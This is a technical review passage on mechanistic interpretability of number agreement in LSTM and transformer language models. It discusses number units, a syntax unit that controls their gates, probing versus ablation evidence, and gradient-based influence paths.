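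The score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a higher "plural" score to a randomly chosen sentence with a plural subject than to a randomly chosen one with a singular subject. Perfect classification gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. King and Dehaene prefer AUC to accuracy because a classifier trained at one time and tested at another may put every case in the same category. If activity drifted so that all scores rose, the classifier might label every sentence plural and get half of them wrong, but the AUC would still be 1 as long as the sentences with plural subjects had the highest scores.

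Lakretz and colleagues tested only SP and PS sentences, in which the two nouns differ in number. Without units 776 and 988, the classifier could still identify the subject's number for several words, up to the article before the attractor. At the attractor, the AUC fell to around zero. Classifiers using only 776 or only 988 scored consistently high.

An AUC of zero means that the classifier gave every singular subject a higher "plural" score than every plural subject. If the remaining units had lost the number, the AUC would have been 0.5. Instead, they hold the number of the latest noun, which in these sentences is always the opposite of the subject's. At *cars* in *the boy near the cars*, they take on the pattern that they have after a plural subject, and at *car* in *the boys near the car*, the singular pattern.

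Reversals in brain recordings can be much less complete. In *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*, a classifier was trained to distinguish standard from unexpected sounds using brain activity 114 milliseconds after the sound. Its AUC was 70.7% at that moment and 34.3% at 200 milliseconds. Further analysis suggested that the pattern had only partly reversed and that a different one had also appeared.

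The network could recover the subject's number by reversing the number stored in these units only if it also had information that the two nouns differed. In a test with equal shares of SS, SP, PS and PP sentences, a classifier that followed the latest noun would score 0.5 on the subject's number.

The test doesn't entirely rule out that other units carry the subject's number past the attractor. A classifier trained at the subject would miss a code that first appeared after it. But such a code would have to coexist with the strong signal for the latest noun, and the ablation results suggest that it could contribute little to predicting the verb's number without units 776 and 988.

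Lakretz and colleagues identified ten short-range number units, and removing them together harmed agreement in the easy sentences. Each of these units behaves like the rest of the network. Their output weights separate singular from plural verbs, just as the weights of units 776 and 988 do. While the model processes a noun, that noun's number can be read from each unit's cell with an AUC above 0.9, but the cell switches when a noun of the other number appears.

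Removing all twelve number units also lowered performance significantly in all the easy tasks. The researchers report that both losses were significant but not how large they were, so it is unclear how much short-distance agreement depends on the ten units and how much on the rest of the network. Their comparison with random sets of units is also fairly lenient, because most randomly chosen units have no special connection to verb number. Removing ten other units with equally large output weights would have been a harder test.

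The published Italian model also has ten short-range units. Lakretz and colleagues used the same three criteria for that model: different values for singular and plural, sensitivity to the latest noun, and output weights that separate the two verb forms.

The vectors that represent words before and after the LSTM layers also encode number. Lakretz and colleagues examined the Italian word vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the output vectors for verbs, the direction with the most variation separates singular from plural. In the input vectors for nouns, number appears only in the sixth direction. Because the input vectors already encode number, the LSTM doesn't need to work it out from context for these nouns, but it still has to get the number of the right noun to the verb.

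### When the model chooses the wrong verb

The English model still makes mistakes even though two units hold the subject's number reliably. Lakretz and colleagues note that these long-range units almost always favour the right verb form, even in sentences where the network picks the wrong one. They suggest that the short-range units, which follow the attractor, may outweigh the long-range units.

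The model could make an agreement error even if unit 988 holds the right number throughout, because the output layer sums the contributions of many units. Suppose that unit 988 adds 0.8 in favour of *greets*, while each of the ten short-range units holds the plural of *cars* and adds 0.1 in favour of *greet*. The total is 0.2 in favour of *greet*, so the model chooses the wrong verb form. On this account, attractor errors come from competition between signals, not from a loss of memory.

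Lakretz and colleagues describe their observation as qualitative, give no figures for it, and leave how the units interact to later work. But two other studies fit the idea. In one, *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) found that an attractor adds its own contribution to the verb, in the opposite direction to the subject's, without reducing the subject's. They also found that one main path carries agreement in a variety of contexts, which fits less easily with a separate route for short distances.

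The other study, *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), examined Basque using a different kind of network, a bidirectional LSTM trained to recover suffixes. Even when the network predicted a wrong suffix, classifiers could largely extract the information needed for the right one from the network's state.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, found signs of an earlier problem. They studied the same published English model using probes they call diagnostic classifiers. They trained one for each of ten components (the output, cell state and three gates of each layer) on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb. Each classifier predicted from the component's activity at any word whether the main verb was singular or plural. They then tested the classifiers separately on sentences the model got right and sentences it got wrong. The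 table gives the average accuracy over all words, in per cent.

| Component | First layer, right verb | First layer, wrong verb | Second layer, right verb | Second layer, wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 74 | 57 | 90 | 62 |
| Cell state | 76 | 58 | 91 | 65 |
| Forget gate | 69 | 55 | 86 | 61 |
| Input gate | 68 | 56 | 86 | 60 |
| Output gate | 69 | 56 | 87 | 60 |

The second layer encodes number more clearly than the first, which is consistent with the number units being there. The gates also encode number, as one would expect if some input gates open for only one number, singular or plural. However, the classifiers use all 650 units of a layer at once, so they can't identify which units matter.

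To see when the errors arise, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each word position and tested it at all the other positions. In their sentences, the attractor came three words after the subject, and the verb came three words after the attractor. The attractor caused only a slight dip in accuracy in sentences that the model got right. In sentences that it got wrong, accuracy fell below chance for the two words after the attractor.

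Giulianelli and colleagues take this to mean that the model's state no longer contains the number. A score below chance suggests instead that the attractor's number has replaced the subject's, as in the reversal that Lakretz and colleagues found. The evidence is limited, though, because some sets of sentences with errors contained as few as 50.

More surprisingly, the classifiers were already less accurate for these sentences at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues had picked these sentences because the model chose the wrong verb, which partly explains the low scores near the verb but can't as easily explain a difference so early in the sentence. They conclude that an important part of the problem is that the model encodes the subject's number badly from the start.

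This seems to conflict with the remark that the long-range units almost always encode the correct number. Units 776 and 988 are among the 650 that the second-layer classifiers take as input, so a classifier that relied on those two should have done well even on the model's errors. But a classifier trained on ordinary sentences need not rely on them, because the short-range units are just as informative whenever no attractor intervenes. The studies also used different sentences. Those from Wikipedia have far more varied nouns and structures than the constructed ones, and the long-range units may fail more often on them. Reading only units 776 and 988 in the sentences that the model gets wrong would help settle the question.

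The two studies agree more closely on how the code changes over time. Giulianelli and colleagues found that classifiers trained at the subject worked poorly at later words, while classifiers trained at one word between the subject and verb also worked at the other words in between. They infer that the model has a short-lived "surface" code at the subject and a more stable "deep" code afterwards, which is clearest in the outputs and cell states of the second layer. The short-range and long-range units could underlie these two codes, but Giulianelli and colleagues did not look at single units.

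They tested whether the model uses the number information that the classifiers detect. They stopped the model just after the subject and applied four classifiers, trained on the outputs and cell states of both layers, to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. They compared each prediction with the right answer and calculated how to change the model's activity to reduce the error. They then made a small change in that direction and let the model process the rest of the sentence as usual.

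One of their examples is *An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests*, which contains no plural noun that might cause an agreement error. The model had scored *suggest* slightly higher than *suggests*. After the change, it scored *suggests* higher by 0.75, apparently in log probability, which would make the right form about twice as probable as the wrong one. The scores of the words in between hardly changed. In general, the classifiers continued to identify the number more accurately at later words, even from the gates, which the researchers had not altered directly.

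On the English test set of Gulordava and colleagues, the intervention raised accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on the 41 ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the 369 nonsense ones. Errors fell from nine to six and from 108 to 90, respectively. A badly encoded subject may therefore explain only some of the errors, although a larger change might have corrected more.

The gain shows that the activity the classifiers use can affect the verb, which a probe alone cannot establish. A comparison with random changes of the same size would strengthen this evidence. The experimenters supplied the right answer for each sentence, so the gain doesn't show that the model could correct itself. The intervention is weaker evidence of where the number is stored, because it adjusted the outputs and cell states of all 1,300 units at once.

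## The syntax unit: does sentence structure control the storage?

The recordings show that the gates of units 776 and 988 open and shut at the right words, but not why. Lakretz and colleagues expected other units to control the gates, so they looked for units that carry information about sentence structure and then checked whether any of these connect to the number units.

### Reading depth from the network

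As a measure of structure they used syntactic depth, the number of open nodes in the sentence's syntactic tree at each word. Open nodes are, roughly, the words and phrases that have not yet combined into a larger phrase. One of their examples has these counts:

| Ten | really | ecstatic | cousins | of | four | teachers | are | quickly | laughing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

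The count stays at 3 at *cousins* because *really* and *ecstatic* have combined into one phrase by then. It falls from 6 to 2 at *are*, where the seven-word subject counts as one node and the verb as the other.

Depth usually grows as a sentence goes on, so a unit that only counted words would appear to track it. To make depth independent of position, Lakretz and colleagues generated 300 random sentences of each length from 2 to 25 words and sampled words evenly from every combination of position (7th to 12th word) and depth (3 to 8). This gave 4,033 positions from 1,303 sentences, or about 112 for each of the 36 combinations.

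They then fitted a linear regression to predict depth from the outputs of all the units, with a penalty on large weights. The regression explained 85% of the variance in depth on held-out data, and adding word frequency to the predictors made almost no difference. Neither control accounts for the type of word, though. Depth tends to fall at a verb like *are* and rise at a preposition like *of*, so some of the 85% may come from information about the current word rather than from a record of the phrases before it.

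### Information that a network holds but may not use

The regression is a probe, so it can't show whether the network uses the depth that can be read from its activity. Linzen and Baroni illustrate this limit with a 2018 study by McCoy and colleagues of networks that turn statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, but a network that follows a shortcut moves the first auxiliary instead. Classifiers could read both auxiliaries from the networks' activity, regardless of which one the networks moved.

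In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested depth itself. They trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on sequences of nested brackets. Depth here is the number of brackets still open, so in ([{}]) it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. To predict the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

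In the harder versions of the task, with up to 40 types of bracket, a linear probe explained between 71% and 89% of the variance in depth, a range that includes the LSTM's figure. But removing the directions the probe relied on did not lower accuracy on brackets that close at least ten positions after they open. Masking the attention connection to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, while masking a randomly chosen connection cut it by 1.4.

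"Unused" slightly overstates this result. The accuracy score covers only the choice of closing bracket, and a model could still use depth to predict where a sequence may end. Sharma and colleagues also removed directions found by their probes from the two vectors that an attention head compares to compute its weights. Attention to the correct bracket then fell by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that attention probably uses the decoded information, although removing it from the residual stream has little effect.

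They also ran a small pilot on number agreement. The same kind of transformer read template sentences with one subject and up to three nouns in prepositional phrases, and chose the right verb number in over 99% of them. A probe recovered the subject's number almost perfectly. In three of four training runs, masking one attention connection, from the verb's position to the subject, reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, they had to mask it in both layers.

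Sharma and colleagues count the pilot as another example of decodable but unnecessary information, but they report no ablation of the decoded variables in it. The pilot does show that the model depends on one route for the subject's number. The evidence that a structural variable can be decodable yet make no difference to the task therefore rests on the bracket results. Those results are enough to rule out treating the LSTM's R² of 0.85 as evidence of a syntactic mechanism.

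### Removing the syntax units together

The regression was only part of Lakretz and colleagues' evidence. They selected the units whose regression weights were more than three standard deviations from the mean (beyond about ±0.24) and called these the syntax units. All of them are in the second layer.

A large weight is only a rough guide to a unit's importance. When several units' activities rise and fall together, a regression can divide the weight among them in many ways and predict depth about equally well. Lakretz and colleagues therefore ablated all the syntax units at once and compared the effect on agreement to the effects of ablating 1,000 random sets of the same number of units.

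Agreement got worse in the sentences with an intervening noun. The loss was clearest for singular subjects in the NounPP template (*the boy near the cars greets*; p < 0.001) and only marginally significant for plural subjects in that template (p = 0.052). It was also significant when an adverb followed the prepositional phrase (p = 0.011 for singular subjects and 0.034 for plural ones) and on the natural sentences from Wikipedia (p = 0.024).

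A p-value of 0.024 here means that roughly 24 of the 1,000 random sets did at least as much damage. Correcting for five separate tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and only the first result passes. This correction is probably too strict, since the tests are related and all five results point the same way. But the evidence is still much weaker than for units 776 and 988. Lakretz and colleagues don't report the size of the losses, so we can't tell how much the syntax units matter.

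Still, removing the LSTM units that best predict depth harmed agreement more than removing random units did. In the bracket transformers, by contrast, removing the directions that best predicted the distance between brackets in the tree did much less harm than removing random directions. Removing two directions chosen by the probe caused an average loss of zero, compared with 19.7 points for two random directions.

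### Unit 1150 and its connections

Among the syntax units that Lakretz and colleagues recorded, unit 1150 stood out. Its cell state rises from the subject to the verb and drops abruptly right after the verb, whether the words in between are two adverbs (*the boy most probably greets*) or a prepositional phrase. The unit also had one of the highest weights in the regression.

The researchers then added sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, as in *the boy that likes the cars greets*. Unit 1150 stays active until the main verb, even in very long dependencies with two other nouns and two other verbs in between. A unit that stayed active only until the next verb would switch off after *likes*. The activity therefore fits better with a signal that the main subject's verb is still to come than with depth alone, which should also fall at an embedded verb.

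Such a signal would help agreement only if it reached the number units, so Lakretz and colleagues compared the weights of all connections into those units' forget and input gates. They scaled each weight by the sending unit's highest output on NounPP sentences. The table shows how many standard deviations the weights from unit 1150 lie from the average.

| Receiving unit | Forget gate | Input gate |
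|---|---|---|
| 776 (plural) | 8.1 | −16.2 |
| 988 (singular) | 11.2 | −7.2 |

The most extreme of 650 weights drawn from a normal distribution would typically lie a little over three standard deviations from the mean. All four weights from unit 1150 are far beyond that, and they are the strongest that these gates receive from any unit.

Their signs matter as much as their size. Each gate adds up its weighted inputs and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ. Separating the part that comes from unit 1150 gives

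$$f_t = \sigma(w_f\,h^{1150}_{t-1} + r_f) \qquad i_t = \sigma(w_i\,h^{1150}_{t-1} + r_i)$$

where $h^{1150}_{t-1}$ is the output of unit 1150 at the previous word, $w_f$ and $w_i$ are its weights to the two gates, and $r_f$ and $r_i$ stand for all other input. The weight $w_f$ is strongly positive and $w_i$ strongly negative. While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gate towards 1 and the input gate towards 0. The cell update from the opening section then reduces to

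$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t \approx C_{t-1}$$

and the number unit keeps what it has.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that unit 1150 has an output of 0.8, that $w_f$ is 5 and $w_i$ is −5, and that the other inputs cancel out. The forget gate is then σ(4) = 0.98 and the input gate is σ(−4) = 0.02. If a number unit's cell holds −1.2 and an attractor gives a candidate value of 0.9, the cell changes only slightly, to about −1.16. If the output of unit 1150 were −0.8 instead, the gates would swap values and the cell would change to about 0.86, close to the attractor's candidate value.

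Lakretz and colleagues call unit 1150's positive signal a "remember flag". The unit becomes negative at the end of the dependency, and they call this signal an "update flag" because it clears the number units and lets them take in new content. Unit 1150's gradual rise would also fit the one oddity in the recordings of the number units, which is that their input gates are not fully shut at the word after the subject.

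This evidence is persuasive because it comes from separate sources. The regression singled out unit 1150 for predicting depth, using sentences unrelated to the agreement tests. The same unit also had the strongest connections to both number units, with the signs that a memory control would need.

### What happens without unit 1150

Unit 1150 did not stand out in the single-unit ablations, so removing it was less damaging than removing the number units. If it controlled the number units by itself, removing it should have been just as damaging.

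The gate equations suggest how this could happen. Ablation sets $h^{1150}$ to zero, so the unit sends neither flag and only $r_f$ and $r_i$ control the gates. In the invented example these are zero, so both gates would be 0.5 and the cell would move from −1.2 to −0.15, losing most of the number information. In the real network, agreement mostly survives, so the remaining inputs, perhaps including other units, the constants in the gates and the current word, probably provide much of the same control. Unit 1150 would then be the strongest single influence on the gates, but not an indispensable one.

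Setting unit 1150 to zero is also a mild intervention, because the unit signals with positive and negative values. A stronger test would force it to a negative value at *cars* and check whether the number units store the attractor's number. Forcing it to stay positive after the verb should stop them from storing the next subject's number. If both predictions held, they would show that the unit controls the gates much more directly than connection weights can.

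The other syntax units are harder to interpret because their activity followed no easily readable pattern and they had no clear connections to the number units. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that they serve other syntactic functions, or possibly functions unrelated to syntax. Some of the damage from removing all the syntax units may have come from removing unit 1150.

Linzen and Baroni's account of the mechanism therefore goes slightly beyond the evidence. In their review, they describe the two number units as linked to a distributed circuit that records sentence structure, and conclude that the network implements "a genuine syntax-based rule". The original study, which Baroni co-wrote, found several units that predict depth, but only one with clear connections to the number units. The evidence supports the view that this unit controls the number units together with others that have not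 been identified.

The evidence also comes mainly from one network. Lakretz and colleagues do not say whether the other English models they checked had a unit like 1150. In their study of Italian, they did not look for syntax units because they lacked the resources. They argue that similar units must exist there because the Italian model handles long-distance agreement correctly. Something must control the model's gates, but correct agreement doesn't show that whatever controls them follows sentence structure, because some shortcuts also give the right verb.

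### The first noun or the subject?

In all the ablation templates, the subject is the first noun of the sentence, so the first-noun shortcut would pass all these tests. The pilot by Sharma and colleagues has the same weakness if its subject always comes first, as the template suggests. They take equal accuracy with zero to three attractors as ruling out a positional shortcut, but a first-noun rule would produce the same result.

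Kuncoro and colleagues found evidence in 2018 that LSTM language models rely too much on the first noun. An even more local rule, ignoring any noun that follows a preposition, would work in the NounPP template.

Sentences with relative clauses partly address this objection. Unit 1150 keeps its signal through one or two other verbs, so the network isn't just holding a number until the next verb. But the main subject is also the first noun in these sentences. The recordings therefore show that the network can detect when the dependency ends, but not what determines which noun's number it stores.

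In sentences with two successive clauses, the Italian model's main number unit empties after the first clause's verb and then stores the number of the second clause's subject, so it isn't tied to the first noun of the sentence. In *il figlio che il ragazzo osserva evita* ("the son that the boy observes avoids"), the unit holds the number of *figlio* throughout.

An adjusted shortcut could still fit both results by storing the first noun after each completed clause, holding it until a verb, and skipping one extra verb whenever *che* follows a noun instead of a verb. But that rule roughly describes how clauses nest, so the remaining disagreement is about how far the network's sensitivity to structure extends beyond common patterns. The reply also has a gap, because its evidence comes from two different networks. The English recordings show a controller that lasts through relative clauses, while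 the Italian ones show a number unit that resets, with no known controller.

### Where shortcuts show up in behaviour

A network that has learned a general rule should make errors on different sentences from one that relies on a set of shortcuts. Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, compared the errors of LSTMs with those of people. The networks made many more errors when the subject contained a relative clause (*the demo tape that promoted the rock singers*) than when it contained a prepositional phrase (*the demo tape from the popular rock singers*). Error rates reached 30% for networks of 50 units and 24% for networks of 1,000. People made slightly more errors with prepositional phrases.

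Linzen and Leonard traced the problem to the networks treating relative clauses as short. English has no word that marks the end of a relative clause, so a network has to infer where it ends. In *the lion that the tigers*, the next verb should agree with *tigers*. When Linzen and Leonard lengthened the clause to *the lion that the extremely hungry tigers*, the networks more often chose the verb for *lion*, as if the clause were already over, even though *tigers* was still the word just before the verb. They also compared *the bird that ate the worms near the trees* with *the bird near the trees that eats the worms*. The error rate was more than twice as high for the second phrase, where the relative clause is next to the main verb. This would be expected if the networks treat a recent *that* as a sign that the clause is still open.

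These networks had a single layer and learned only to predict the number of the next verb, so they may have found a different solution from the language model that contains unit 1150. Linzen and Leonard still give a reason to re-examine that unit. The published recordings average over sentences built from fixed templates, each with relative clauses of a single length. A unit that responded to how long ago *that* appeared could therefore look much like one that registers the end of a clause. Recording unit 1150 while adding adjectives inside the clause would help distinguish the two.

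Shortcuts can also account for a large part of a good average score. Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021), in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, studied the French rule that a past participle agrees with an object that comes before it, as in *les offres que les directeurs ont acceptées* ("the offers that the directors have accepted"). They considered four shortcuts, which copy the number of the first noun, the last noun, the last word marked for number, or the majority of such words. The last-noun rule was right in 88.6% of their sentences and the first-noun rule in 69.5%, while the LSTM language models they trained were right in 80.8%.

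They then sorted the sentences by how many of the four shortcuts gave the right form. The accuracies below are percentages, averaged over three models of each kind.

| Shortcuts that work | Sentences | LSTMs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32,311 | 96.4 | 99.0 |
| 3 | 13,222 | 84.0 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 8,869 | 66.5 | 89.5 |
| 1 | 10,946 | 55.7 | 84.2 |
| 0 | 3,149 | 34.9 | 74.1 |

In *le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées* ("the number of offers that the director has accepted"), every shortcut gives the singular, but the participle must be plural to match *offres*. The LSTMs did worse than chance on sentences like this, where no shortcut works. A preference for the singular may be part of the cause, since they got 96.4% of singular participles right but only 51.6% of plural ones. The transformers did much better. When Li and colleagues shuffled the words before the participle,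 the transformers' accuracy on these sentences fell from 74.1% to 32.6%, so they relied on word order and not just on which words were present.

The French results show that an LSTM trained on ordinary text can score about 80% on an agreement task and still fail most of the cases that require using sentence structure. They don't show that unit 1150 follows a shortcut, because they concern a harder rule, in which the participle is never next to the noun it agrees with, and Li and colleagues did not examine their models' internal activity.

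This is compatible with the 2019 claim by Lakretz and colleagues that superficial heuristics cannot *entirely* explain agreement and that the network had learned structure "to some extent". Their network contains short-range number units alongside the units that respond to structure. Researchers still dispute the balance between heuristics and structure in newer models. In 2025, *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* argued that the uneven errors of transformer language models may reflect specific patterns or surface heuristics instead of a general agreement rule.

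Sentences whose first noun is not the subject, such as *near the cars the boy greets*, would be the most useful test of unit 1150. If the unit tracks the span from subject to verb, it should become active at *boy*. If it helps implement a rule that the verb agrees with the first noun, it should already be active at *cars*, and the number units would carry the plural to the verb.

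## Tracing gradients from subject to verb

The weights from unit 1150 show what could control the number units, but not how the number of *boy* reaches *greets* through the network. In 2020, Lu and colleagues used derivatives to trace that path, with the same LSTM and sentences as the ablation study. They calculated how much a small change in the subject's number would change the model's choice of verb, and which gates and cells would pass the change along.

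### Measuring the influence of number

The calculation needs a single quantity to explain. Lu and colleagues used the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms:

$$q = s(\text{right form}) - s(\text{wrong form})$$

If *s* is the score before the model converts it to a probability, *q* is the logarithm of the ratio of the two forms' probabilities, which is the agreement gap for one sentence. The results hardly changed when all words of the right number were compared with all words of the wrong number.

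The calculation also needs a way to vary the subject's number gradually. English has nothing between *boy* and *boys*, but the model receives each word as a list of 650 numbers, and these can take any value. Lu and colleagues used the point halfway between the two forms as a number-neutral noun:

$$x^0 = \frac{x^{\text{boy}} + x^{\text{boys}}}{2}$$

No real word has this vector, so it never appeared in the model's training. The justification for using it is earlier work on analogies, which found that simple arithmetic on word vectors often preserves meaning.

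The gradient of *q* is the list of its derivatives with respect to each of the 650 numbers. A gradient at a single point can be misleading, because the functions inside the network flatten out. Suppose *q* = tanh(3*x*), with *x* = 0 for the neutral noun and *x* = 1 for the real one. Moving from the neutral noun to the real one raises *q* by 0.995, but the slope at *x* = 1 is only 0.03, which would make *x* seem almost irrelevant.

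Lu and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over points along the straight line from the neutral noun to the real one, a technique with the name integrated gradients. Multiplying the average by the difference between the two vectors gives the full change in *q*:

$$(x - x^0)\cdot \overline{\nabla q} = q(x) - q(x^0)$$

Flat slopes are also a problem in current transformers. A score based on one gradient can be close to zero for a component that matters a great deal, so Li and Subramani used averaged gradients in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

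### Splitting the influence into paths

The average gradient measures how much the subject's number matters, but not how it reaches the verb. The chain rule of calculus provides the route. If *x* affects *q* only through two intermediate values *a* and *b*, then

$$\frac{dq}{dx} = \frac{\partial q}{\partial a}\frac{da}{dx} + \frac{\partial q}{\partial b}\frac{db}{dx}$$

The derivative of the output with respect to the input is a sum of terms, one for each path between them. In the LSTM, a path is a chain of gates, candidates, cells and outputs, and its influence is the product of the derivatives along the chain. The sign of a path's attribution shows whether the path favours the right verb form (positive) or the wrong one (negative).

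The cell update is $C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t$, so the derivative along the direct connection from one cell state to the next is the forget gate $f_t$. Over several words, the derivative along this path is the product of the forget gates. If the gate is 0.98 at each of five words, the product is 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90, and most of the influence remains. If the gate is 0.70, the product is 0.70⁵ ≈ 0.17.

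Information about number can also pass through a gate. The gradient along such a path is multiplied by the slope of the gate's sigmoid function, which for the forget gate is $f_t(1 - f_t)$. This slope is never more than 0.25, and is only about 0.02 when the gate is at 0.98. When the forget gate is near 1 and the cell keeps most of its content, small changes in number therefore pass much more easily through the content than through the forget gate.

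For the same reason, the method is poorly suited to finding units that control how number is stored, such as unit 1150. If that unit behaves identically after singular and plural subjects, its derivative with respect to number is zero and no influence passes through it, even though it helps keep the forget gates near 1.

The number of paths grows quickly with the distance between subject and verb. Within one layer, a word can affect a unit's output through the candidate or any of the three gates, which makes four routes. In *the boy greets*, the model predicts the verb as soon as it has processed *boy*, so there are only 4 × 4 = 16 paths through the two layers. Adding *near the car* after *boy* raises the total to 6,946, and one more adverb raises it to 41,561.

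### One path among thousands

Despite these numbers, the same path had the largest positive attribution in every sentence type that Lu and colleagues report. They call it the primary path. The subject's number enters the first layer's cells through the candidate at *boy*. Still at *boy*, it leaves through that layer's output and enters the second layer's cells, again through the candidate. It stays in those cells until the model has to predict the verb, then leaves through the second layer's output.

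This is the same storage scheme seen in the recordings, but here no unit was chosen in advance. The table gives the percentage of all positive attribution from the subject that flows through the primary path.

| Template | Number of paths | Singular subject | Plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16 | 47 | 33 |
| NounPP | 6,946 | 10 | 5 |
| NounPPAdv | 41,561 | 7 | 3 |

With equal shares, each of the 41,561 paths would have 0.0024%, so a 3% share is about 1,250 times as large. But the other paths still account for 97% of the positive attribution. Lu and colleagues conclude that the other paths' overall contribution is insignificant compared with the primary path's, but these shares alone don't establish that.

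They could still be right if the other paths largely cancel out. For example, if all positive paths add up to 10 and all negative ones to −9.5, the net influence is 0.5. A path with 3% of the positive total then contributes 0.3, more than half of the net. Shares of positive attribution alone aren't enough to distinguish this case from one in which thousands of weak paths produce most of the net influence.

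The primary path is also less dependable for plural subjects. Lu and colleagues compared its attribution with that of a random path in a random sentence. The primary path's attribution was practically always higher for singular subjects, but only 91% to 93% of the time for plural ones. The path probably contributes little, or even favours the wrong verb, in a minority of plural sentences. If the exceptions were instead spread evenly across NounPP sentences, some 500 to 600 other paths would have higher attribution in each one, which would be odd for the path with the largest average.

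Lu and colleagues expect the primary path's share to keep shrinking as sentences get longer, until no path stands out and the model relies on something closer to heuristics. They could not easily test this, because the number of paths grows exponentially.

Larger networks raise the same problem, and later work avoided listing every path. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) searched a small version of BERT, a transformer that predicts masked words, keeping only the position through which most influence passed at each layer. In their example sentences, the subject's influence on the correct verb was again positive and the attractor's was negative. The subject's number passed through skip connections at the subject's own position until an attention head in the last layer moved it to the verb. Skip connections copy a layer's input to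 its output, so they have a derivative of 1, like a fully open forget gate.

*Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) replaces the sum in the chain rule with a maximum, which finds the strongest path without computing the others separately. In BERT, the strongest path from the subject had a larger gradient than the strongest path from attractors. Both results show where gradients are large, but neither shows what happens to the verb when the path is missing.

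### The same two units

Lu and colleagues then split the primary path by unit, but only along the part where the second layer's cells store the grammatical number. Each cell's memory connects directly only to itself, so this gives 650 paths, one per unit. The connections between the two layers are dense, and splitting them too would have produced far too many paths.

Two units had consistently higher attributions than the rest. Lu and colleagues number them 125 and 337, counting from zero within the second layer. That layer begins at unit 651, so these are units 776 and 988, the two number units from the ablation study, although Lu and colleagues match 125 with 988 and 337 with 776. The chance of picking that pair at random from the layer's 650 units is 1 in 210,925.

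Different methods do not always agree this closely. When Li and Subramani ranked neurons in five transformers with two gradient-based methods, only 16% of the neurons selected by either method for the same task were selected by both. The LSTM result is more convincing because ablation, which does not use gradients, had already identified the same units.

The evidence for "only two neurons", as Lu and colleagues put it, is weaker. They report that, for subjects, each unit's attribution exceeds that of a random other unit 97% to 100% of the time. This ranking doesn't show how much of the path's influence the two units carry, or how far behind the third unit is. The split also leaves out everything outside the primary path, which accounts for more than half of the positive attribution even in the simplest sentences.

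Within these limits, the gradients seem to contradict the ablation study on which subjects each unit handles. Removing unit 776 seriously hurt performance only with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 only with singular ones, yet both units have high attributions for singular and plural subjects alike. Lu and colleagues suggest that the ablations produced this difference between singular and plural by treating zero as a neutral state.

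An example with invented numbers shows how both results can be true. Suppose that unit 988 adds 0.8 to the score of *greets* after a singular subject, nothing after a plural one, and 0.4 after the neutral noun. Changing the neutral noun to *boy* adds 0.4 to the score of the right verb. Changing it to *boys* takes 0.4 from the score of the wrong verb, which improves *q* by the same amount. The unit therefore has equal influence for singular and plural subjects. But setting the unit to zero lowers *q* by 0.8 after *boy* and has no effect after *boys*, where the unit was already at zero.

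On this reading, unit 988 carries information about both numbers because it is active for one and inactive for the other. The names "singular unit" and "plural unit" are still accurate, since they describe when each unit is active.

The studies' findings also differ for short sentences. Ablating either unit hardly affected *the boy greets*, but both units have high attributions there. Lu and colleagues infer that these are also the only units that matter for short-distance agreement, and that influence paths reveal this better than "association-based methods such as ablation". That description is wrong because ablation is an intervention. The high attributions also don't contradict the ablation result.

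Accuracy changes only when *q* changes sign. If the correct verb leads by 4.0 and unit 988 supplies 0.8 of that, the lead without the unit is still 3.2 and the model's prediction stays the same. A unit can therefore be the largest single contributor in an easy sentence without being needed. In *the boy greets*, the cell doesn't have to store the subject's number, since it enters and leaves the cell at the same word.

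The word "only" does conflict with the evidence. Removing the ten short-range units together reduced accuracy on easy sentences more than removing random units did. In their later study, Lakretz and colleagues argued that removing a long-range unit leaves short dependencies intact because of these short-range units. High attributions for units 776 and 988 are compatible with that explanation.

### Zero, the average or the best constant

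The dispute over neutral values affects how to interpret the ablation results. Lu and colleagues used average values in their interventions because setting a gate to zero shuts it, which is a drastic change rather than a neutral one. This objection applies less directly to Lakretz and colleagues, who describe fixing a unit's activation at zero, not shutting all its gates. But zero isn't a neutral activation for unit 988 either, because it is close to the value the unit normally holds after a plural subject.

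The average is not obviously neutral either. If a unit holds −1.2 after singular subjects and 0 after plural ones, its average over a balanced test set is −0.6, a value it may never take in a real sentence. With twice as many singular subjects as plural ones, the average would be −0.8, closer to the singular value. In the earlier example, replacing 988's contribution with its average of 0.4 would reduce the right verb's advantage by 0.4, whether the subject is singular or plural. Mean ablation should therefore produce smaller losses than zero ablation, but for both singular and plural subjects. Repeating the single-unit ablations of 776 and 988 with average values would test this.

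*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) avoids an arbitrary choice of replacement value by replacing a component with the constant that damages the model's performance least. Any constant removes the same information about the input, so extra damage from using zero or the average must come from the inserted value disrupting the rest of the network. For unit 988, the best constant would show how much of the loss on SP sentences comes from missing information.

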